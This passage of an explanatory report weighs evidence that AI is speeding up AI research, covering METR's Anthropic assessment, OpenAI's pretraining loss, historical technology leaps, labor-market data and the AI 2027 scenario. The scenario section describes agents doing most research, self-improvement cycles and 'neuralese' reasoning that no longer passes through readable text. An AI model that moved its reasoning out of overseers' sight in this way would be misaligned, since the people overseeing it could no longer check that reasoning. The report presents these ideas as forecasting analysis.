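The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's recent gains look larger than they were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

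METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but thinks other causes mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it contained confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed what kinds of evidence were redacted. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment is therefore stronger evidence than a company's account of itself, but weaker than a study whose data anyone can examine.

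*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in an earlier disclosure, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In a separate review of that document, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July.

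The data may also show a single jump followed by a gentler acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest one jump at Mythos, Anthropic's line of larger models, with no other change of pace. Scores for unreleased models make that harder to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits METR's graph quite well. Only a few models come after the jump, so the data can't show how much of the gain came from using AI in research and how much from training a larger model once.

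AI progress has also accelerated before, when agents did little research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's follow-up, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found no acceleration on one of four measures, a coding test that gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. A new training method can therefore almost double the pace on popular measures without any feedback loop. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so its figure of 1.9 comes on top of most of that earlier acceleration.

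### From faster progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace of progress, it must have made the company's researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works backward from that pace, which depends on both better software and more computing power. Only the software part has sped up, so if computing power used to supply between a third and half of all progress, software must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total.

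Labor is also only one input to better software. If labor and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, research effort is proportional to the square root of labor, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Ten times the labor here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in a day, which is more useful than having ten times as many researchers. In informal reports, Anthropic's employees estimate that internal models speed up their own work about 12 times.

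The calculation can also be run in reverse to test the computing objection. If σ were 0.5 and labor and experiments mattered equally, no amount of AI labor could more than double research effort. Software then couldn't improve 2.5 times as fast without more chips or better use of them. METR's finding is therefore evidence against the strictest form of the objection, at least at the current stage. It doesn't show that σ will stay high once AI labor has grown another hundredfold and the experiments that need little compute are done.

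A developer's rate of progress can also stay steady while agents do a growing share of its research. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress without AI might have slowed by, say, 30% in a year, and agents might have made up the difference. A capability index would then show no acceleration, even though agents had contributed a great deal.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI has published a measure that depends much less on the choice of benchmark. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss for each token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct token a 60% chance would have a loss of 0.51.

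The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the average (geometric) probability that models gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

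This looks like the strongest sign of acceleration, but a backlog of delayed work could also explain it. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026 and benefited from two years of research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. The company's president described a model from about that time as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as OpenAI uses up the backlog, whereas the steep decline should continue if AI-driven research is responsible.

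The measurements may be part of the reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed partway through the series how it divides text into tokens, and that the test sample is small. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out.

Loss also misses much of what makes an agent useful. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and could do far more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively, largely because of reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) made the same point about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4.

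In 2026, OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its trend while broader capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. A model that predicts text better may gain less from thinking longer, so its total ability would rise less than expected from its loss. A sevenfold change in the loss trend is therefore no reason to think that agents are improving seven times as fast.

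### Faster tasks and faster research

Figures for individual tasks and workers are usually much higher than figures for overall progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR (2026) urges great caution with these self-reports and warns that it is hard to infer research progress from the amount of code.

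Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much the increase in code raised research output. If each line is as good and as concise as before, all the economic models Kwa examined imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output at Anthropic. Others at METR disagree. A simple example shows how much the assumption about quality matters. Suppose research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, with other work unchanged. Eight times as much code then doubles research output. But if agents write three lines where a person would have written one, useful code grows only 2.7-fold and research output rises by 39%.

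Researchers also spend time choosing questions, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. An agent that prepares an experiment in an hour instead of a day saves little time if the experiment then runs for two weeks. OpenAI's rising success rates on delegated tasks do not show whether those tasks were holding up the research.

Even a real acceleration in research may be temporary if agents can improve only part of a system. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computing power, and agents make the first stage ten times as efficient. Training then uses 55% as much computing power as before, which makes it 1.8 times as efficient overall. Another tenfold improvement in the first stage raises overall efficiency by only about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect agents to help most where results are easy to check,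 such as making a trained model run faster, and less with the basic design of models.

Such improvements may also raise narrow abilities more than broad ones. An AI system could become excellent at optimizing training code without getting better at negotiating a contract or managing a hospital ward. AI would then keep speeding up research inside AI companies while the rest of the economy changed slowly. METR's evidence doesn't rule this out, since it comes mainly from tasks with clear answers.

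### How to recognize a self-sustaining loop

In a self-sustaining loop, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even with the same staff and chips. A higher pace is not enough to show such a loop, because a one-time change can raise the pace and leave it there. METR's figure of 1.9 compares one year with an earlier period, so it can't show whether the pace is still rising. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding as well.

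If a repeat assessment in a year found the pace still at about twice the old rate, that would suggest a single step up, while a pace of three or four times the old rate would suggest that the gains are compounding. Smaller differences will be hard to detect. With λ at 1.2, successive doublings differ by only 13%, far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

No developer will hold its staff and chips constant for a year to run the test, so outsiders have to subtract the effects of changes in both. To help them do this, Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast software efficiency is growing, how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI labor, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Researchers could use these figures to recalculate φ × λ/β regularly and see whether it approaches 1.

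Experiments could measure σ directly. A company might give randomly chosen teams more AI labor, more computing power or both, and compare their results. Surveying managers would be cheaper, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much faster a team would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. But doubling may be too small a change to be informative. If labor and computing power matter equally, doubling labor raises research effort by 33% when σ is 0.5 and by 46% when σ is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. Ten times the labor would multiply research effort by 1.8 when σ is 0.5 and by 4.3 when σ is 2.

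Measuring progress against a fixed target would avoid some of the problems caused by changing benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss about 700-fold, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Developers could repeat this measurement every few months, including for larger models, and record how many people, chips and agents contributed to the improvements. If the yearly factor kept rising while the number of people and chips grew no faster than before, better agents would be the most likely cause.

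## What history and economics say about the pace of wider change

Even if agents greatly speed up AI research, the rest of the economy may take years to use the results. Earlier technologies give some idea of how many years, because historians can trace how suddenly each improved and how long it took to change people's work.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden leaps in 38 technological trends, from the length of bridges to the strength of chess programs. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) measures a leap by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a measure had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the invention arrived 95 years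 early.

The group found 88 leaps of at least ten years, but many were in short or noisy trends, where a leap is hard to tell from ordinary variation. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes all ten, including these seven:

| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
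| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ship | about 400 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| The Paris Gun, First World War | Height reached by an object | 227 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

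Such leaps are rare. On average, a trend had one about every 1,000 years. The rate for technology in general is probably even lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain leaps.

Some of the leaps happened when progress in one quality suddenly made earlier progress in another useful. The first airplane, in 1903, could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the best ocean liners a few years later. Planes kept getting faster, but none could set an Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When Alcock and Brown did so in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record reflected 16 years of gradual progress all at once. Under the overhang argument, agents would follow the same pattern. Grace points out that anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted the 1957 leap, so a jump of this kind need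 not be a surprise.

A leap in one quality does not always make a technology more useful. The ship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any before it, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives of the same power. Leaps were much more common in single features of a product, such as its size, than in other measures. A leap on one AI benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a leap in how useful agents are.

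The atomic bomb is the best-known case of sudden technological progress, but people still disagree about how sudden it was. In the discussion under *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader counts the slow work of producing uranium and plutonium as part of the progress toward the bomb. Another replies that choosing the right measure and period can make any break in history look smooth.

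More often, a trend changes speed. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. Grace found sharp changes in speed in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a leap. If that pattern holds, fast progress will often continue after a leap, but Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

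AI Impacts' definition makes a jump almost impossible in a trend as fast as METR's. The best agents are a little more than one doubling ahead of the old seven-month trend, so they arrived less than a year early. To count as a jump, an agent would have to arrive ten years early, with a time horizon more than 100,000 times as long as the trend predicted. The rarity of jumps in history is therefore little reassurance to anyone worried about rapid change, since a capability that doubles every few months can transform a field without one.

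### Electric motors and the redesign of factories

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations a few years later. Yet in 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by the late 1980s.

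A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and the machines stood wherever the belts could reach them. When owners switched to electricity, many at first replaced the engine with a big motor and kept the belts. This saved some energy, but people worked much as before.

The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them on one floor, and stop one without stopping the rest. But the new layout usually required a new building, and few owners wanted to tear down a factory that still worked. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first generating stations. David found that the spread of motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

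Rebuilding can even make productivity look worse at first, because it takes labor and money before it produces anything, a point *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* makes about AI. For example, a company whose best managers spend a year reorganizing its claims department around agents pays for that year before it gets any benefit.

The delay depends partly on how long the old equipment lasts. If factories last 40 years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half will have been replaced after 20 years, which is close to what happened with electrification. If companies replace their main software every eight years, half will have replaced it after four. Electrification is therefore good evidence that redesign comes before the largest gains, but weaker evidence that redesign must take decades.

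### Separate speeds for invention, products and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, and expect it to have profound effects, but over decades.

*Lab vs. Life* describes an argument that divides progress into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a new way to train a model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. People start using the product. Finally, organizations change their procedures, and governments change their laws, to get the full benefit. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does little to speed up the other three.

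Suppose it takes six months to invent a model that reads medical scans better than any earlier one. A supplier then takes a year to build it into hospital software, and radiologists take another two years to learn when to trust it. Insurers and regulators then take eight more years to decide who is liable for a missed tumor. The whole process takes 11.5 years, and inventing the model twice as fast would shorten it by only three months.

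In slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan adds an estimate that AI assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, even though many people had tried it. The estimate predates working agents, so it is weak evidence about programming now. But it shows that a large share of workers can use a technology for only a small share of their work.

A September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), warns against assuming that people use AI just because they have access to it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

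Narayanan and Kapoor first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a bias that comes with every new technology. In the guide, they say they now think the feeling has a real basis, because new abilities reach everyone at once and people must keep deciding whether to use them. They believe this speeds up actual adoption only slightly. They also accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, although they expect outside bottlenecks to remain even then.

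They write that neither a disappointing model release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind, because their forecast rests on slow adoption. The fair test of their view is therefore how quickly organizations change. When asked what 2027 would be like, they answered "pretty much like the world in 2025". That still looks plausible for most hospitals and government offices, but it already looks wrong for programmers and mathematicians. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that a gradual start would not show that AI will go on behaving like earlier technologies.

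### Why agents might spread faster

A factory owner who wanted electric power had to buy motors and wait for delivery, but a company can start 10,000 copies of an agent within minutes if enough chips are available. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Demand can grow much faster. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. If all users' demand grew at that pace, a year's growth in capacity would be used up in just over two months, unless the models also became cheaper to run.

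Mathematics shows how fast adoption can be when nothing needs rebuilding. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints (papers that researchers post before formal review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Electric motors took about 14 years to make the same rise in American factories, if they spread along a standard S-shaped curve. Part of the rise in mathematics may have come from researchers becoming more willing to admit using AI. Only 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, so many researchers may still have been using it for smaller jobs. In biology, where experiments need laboratories, 17% of preprints acknowledged using language models.

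Agents can also use the tools people already have, such as email, spreadsheets and other ordinary software, so they don't need a new building or even a new program. How much this helps depends on how well they do the work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted real tasks from Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Research at a specialist institute is more demanding than most office work, but these were tasks people do on a computer every day, and two of the models had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI ability.

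Users' impressions are less reliable than such tests. In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with experienced open-source programmers, who took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools came before the improvement of November 2025, so the 19% figure is out of date. But the programmers' mistake is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them.

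Agents might help companies install them, since they can connect databases, transfer old records and write instructions for staff. Advice would probably help too, as case studies did in the experiment with 515 startups. An agent could study thousands of cases and recommend changes to each company. But the experiment did not test whether agents can do this, and an agent can't approve its own plan. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century despite the obvious drawbacks of delay.

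Falling prices are the most striking evidence for faster diffusion. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 47% every three months, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

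By one article's measure, AI is getting cheaper about four times as fast as DNA sequencing did and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. The price of a given level of ability falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. One reader of the article pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so some of the fall in price may come from subsidies rather than better technology.

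Users may not spend less even when the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running benchmarks had stayed flat or risen, even as the price of any particular score fell. People tend to want the newest model, which may use far more computing power on each question.

Human checking also limits the savings. Suppose a contract review costs $10 for the agent and $40 for a lawyer to check the result. If the agent's price falls 13-fold, the total drops from $50 to about $41. Another 13-fold fall would save only 71 cents.

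### What the national figures show

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), US productivity, or output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% outside farming in the third quarter of 2026. That was the fastest growth since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew at the same rate, and hours worked did not change.

Quarterly figures are noisy, and growth over the whole year was much less dramatic. Productivity rose 2.4% in the year from the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 2.2% a year since 1947. That 0.2-point difference is smaller than the 0.3-point correction to the year's estimate, which had been 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity has grown 2.3% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous 12 years, but agents were not very useful for most of the period since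 2019.

These figures rule out a very large national effect so far, but not a moderate one. If agents made 5% of workers 20% more productive, national productivity would rise by 1%. Spread over two years, that is half a percentage point a year, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

The job figures look more worrying. According to researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that companies were hiring fewer people, not laying more off.

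AI can't easily explain the whole gap. The decline began more than two years before programmers came to rely on agents. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, both of which would have affected office jobs in 2023. The size of the gap also depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued.

Comparing workers who are more and less exposed to AI is more informative. In the year to June 2026, the share of job postings for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, studied new graduates whose college subjects lead to jobs that AI can affect. Among the most exposed, initial employment fell by five percentage points, and initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them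 went into lower-paying industries.

Edlich and Slok (2026) reached a different result in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, which compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 using records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Real wages grew more slowly in occupations where people used AI heavily, but the study found no detectable effect on employment. The wage slowdown was largest among low-paid service workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so some of it may have little to do with AI.

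Both employment results could be right. Suppose an occupation has a million workers and 30,000 graduates try to enter it each year. If the share who succeed falls by five percentage points, 1,500 fewer graduates are hired, equal to 0.15% of the occupation's workers. That matters a great deal to the graduates, but a study of the whole occupation would probably not detect it.

National figures can also miss a rapid change in crime. Polls by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. British and Japanese authorities reported a sharp rise in attacks that autumn. The September poll may have been too early to capture it, and many of the attacks were on companies rather than individuals.

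### From small gains to explosive growth

Forecasts from economic models of AI range from a gain too small to notice to growth faster than any in history. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how easily AI can replace physical and human work.

The smallest estimates come from treating AI as a cheaper way to do a specific list of tasks. If AI cuts costs by 30% in tasks that make up 5% of the economy, output rises by about 1.5%. Spread over ten years, that adds about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. This approach works well for a tool with limited uses, but it assumes that the list of tasks hardly grows.

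Suppose that half of the economy's work is thinking and half is physical or personal, and that AI multiplies the amount of thinking by 100. If extra thinking is a poor substitute for the other half (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), output only doubles, because the number of builders and nurses stays the same. With an elasticity of 1, output rises tenfold, and with 2, about thirtyfold. Earlier automation suggests a low elasticity, as in the weak-link theory, but better robots could raise it.

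Explosive growth requires machines that can do nearly all the work, including making more machines. For example, if a robot could do any job, cost $100,000 and earned $50,000 a year after running costs, its owners could spend half of those earnings on new robots. The robot workforce would then grow by 25% a year and double about every three years. A human workforce can't grow that fast, so today a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs out of people to operate them. If the robots also found ways to build cheaper robots, growth would accelerate until land, energy or materials ran short.

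Progress in robotics may therefore be a better early sign of explosive growth than progress in office work. US factories show no such sign yet. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

### What dependable agents would change first

If agents could work for several weeks with few serious errors, companies would probably start with long jobs that they can check and reverse. An insurer might have agents replace a 30-year-old claims system, a project that managers keep postponing because it is expensive and risky. The agents could run last year's claims through both systems and investigate every payment that differed. The insurer could keep the old system until the new one had matched it for several months.

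Smaller companies could take on work they now find too expensive. A manufacturer with ten employees might bid for foreign contracts if an agent could prepare the documents, follow the customs rules and chase late payments. Larger firms might leave junior posts empty well before they dismissed anyone, because not hiring is easier than firing. An aircraft maker would gain less, since it would still have to test each new part and wait for regulators to approve it.

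In government, agents might at first create more work. They could help thousands of residents write detailed objections to a new housing project, and the planning office would have to answer them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar arms race in legal services, where both sides use AI to produce more and the public gains little. Officials could use their own agents to sort the objections, find missing documents and draft replies. A permit that takes three months because officials are overworked might then take three weeks, unless the law requires a 60-day public consultation.

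Science would change first where researchers work mainly with data and computers. Before a journal published an economics paper, an agent could rerun the analysis, try other reasonable methods and report whether the result held up. Astronomers could have agents search decades of telescope images for objects that nobody had time to look for. In medicine, agents could design a drug trial, find suitable patients and analyze the results within days of the last measurement, but they couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow cancer patients for five years.

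## What forecasts and scenarios assume and how they have fared

A forecast gives a date or a probability that readers can check later, while a scenario describes one possible future as a chain of events. Writing the chain out in detail can expose a step that doesn't follow from the one before, such as a company using more chips than factories could have made by then, but it can't show how likely the chain is. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a 26% chance of happening. The ending may be more likely than that, because other chains can lead to it.

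### The agents in AI 2027

The fullest scenario of a rapid jump is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. The authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A fictional company, OpenBrain, gives more and more of its research to its agents:

| Date in the scenario | Agent | What is new | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
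|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes very well, but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Keeps training every day and runs experiments almost as well as top experts | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the research, and few people can still contribute | 10 times |
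| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human AI researcher | 50 times |

By December 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task.

A speed-up of three means that the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. The authors estimate that better algorithms supply about half of normal AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual rate, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

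AI 2027 allows for bottlenecks. In the scenario's March 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain has enough copies of Agent-3 to do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. Yet its AI research goes only from three times its pace without AI to four times, because experiments still need chips. Progress accelerates again when the agents acquire "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

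Agent-3 depends on two technical advances. The first is a richer internal memory called "neuralese". A model that reasons in text can pass that reasoning forward only as tokens. If each token is one of 100,000 possibilities, it carries about 17 bits of information, roughly as much as one of the thousands of numbers the model uses internally at each step. Neuralese feeds those numbers straight back into the model and could carry over 1,000 times as much information.

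AI 2027 suggests that companies had not adopted neuralese because it makes training slower. When the training text is already known, a model can learn to predict many of its tokens at once, but it has to compute neuralese one step at a time. The scenario assumes that better methods make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027. GPT-6 Astra has since done far better than expected without written reasoning, so models can do more of their thinking internally than forecasters assumed. The result does not show whether OpenAI used anything like neuralese.

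The second advance lets models improve themselves through a cycle called iterated distillation and amplification. The company first uses a lot of computing power on each problem, for example by running many copies of a model and keeping the best answer. It then trains a new model to produce answers of that quality directly, and repeats the process with the new model. AlphaGo learned to play Go at a superhuman level this way.

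The cycle works only if something can judge which answers are best. That is easy in Go and often possible in programming, but the scenario assumes that by early 2027 models can also judge more subjective work. In METR's tests in November 2026, models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption. If models don't learn to judge such work, they might become superhuman at coding but not at choosing research projects.

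AI 2027 describes faster progress than its authors thought typical. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later, and they thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the scenario. In a reply to another forecaster's post, one of them put the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a one-in-five chance that events would move at least that fast.

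### The scenario against events

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. At that pace, progress predicted to take 12 months takes about 18. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, when they had more data.

The scenario most clearly overestimated the pace of progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. It also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the leading American companies were within about two months of one another. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The description of agents as impressive but unreliable was also accurate. Personal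 assistants struggled to attract users, while coding agents spread quickly.

Forecasts can be difficult to grade. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model behind one forecast, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the forecast's published curve, which contained an error. Readers could call the same forecast accurate or much too fast, depending on which comparison they used.

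A typical run of the original model predicted an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. METR's latest results suggest the actual figure is about eight hours, which would be one-fifteenth of the prediction and put agents about 14 months behind at the current rate of doubling. Records from inside companies suggest a larger gap. Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are 111 times those at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google.

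Yet Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has made overall progress there 1.7 times as fast, which they say puts the speed-up of research five months ahead of the scenario. If both measurements are right, agents can speed up research a great deal before they can work alone for weeks. A researcher can break a project into short tasks, hand them to agents and correct the results. Alternatively, METR may have overestimated how much AI contributes.

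The scenario's passages on 2026 predict a bad job market for junior programmers. The evidence on new graduates supports this prediction, although AI may be only part of the reason. The passages do not mention mathematics, where agents have made some of their most striking advances.

### A forecast of slower change

*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that little will have changed by the end of 2027. In this scenario, AI does not outperform most programmers or AI researchers and has taken large numbers of jobs in only a few fields. It doesn't substantially speed up software projects, so nobody can make a 2025-quality video game in a month, which *AI 2027* predicts will be possible. Language models still make mistakes that a five-year-old would not, even as the media praise their test scores. The author expects to still believe that AI makes them less than 25% more productive as a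 programmer.

The prediction about jobs has held up so far, but the one about software already looks wrong for many programmers, judging by their own reports.

The post also predicted that AI would still be unable to make important scientific breakthroughs except by accident. The *AI 2027* author who replied agreed that this was more likely than not, even though *AI 2027* is the best-known fast scenario. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, more than a year before the forecast period ended and sooner than either forecaster had expected.

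### Two assumptions behind the dates

Many forecasts use time horizons to estimate when agents will be able to do all of a company's programming. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, identify two large weaknesses in this method. Nobody knows how long a horizon full automation would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last.

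The table shows how much these assumptions matter. It gives the months until agents reach each horizon, starting from an 80% horizon of eight hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Horizon needed (working time) | Doubling time stays the same | Each doubling takes 10% less time | Each doubling takes 20% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 16 months | 13 months | 11 months |
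| One year | 29 months | 20 months | 15 months |
| Ten years | 41 months | 25 months | 17 months |

The forecasts all use the same measurements, but their dates range from October 2027 to April 2030. METR's past results aren't enough to choose between them.

One argument for a shorter required horizon is that people rarely do a year-long project as a single task. Cotra notes that splitting an hour of debugging among several people would be hopeless, but a team can divide a month-long project fairly well. If large projects are mostly collections of tasks that take a week or two, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others and assigning them work.

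Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project also benefit from understanding the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Still, agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do. If Cotra's argument is even partly right, agents could suddenly become much more useful once they can handle tasks of a few weeks, without any sudden increase in their time horizon.

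### The update of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The dates moved only slightly in August 2026.

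On November 10, the group revised its forecast again. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

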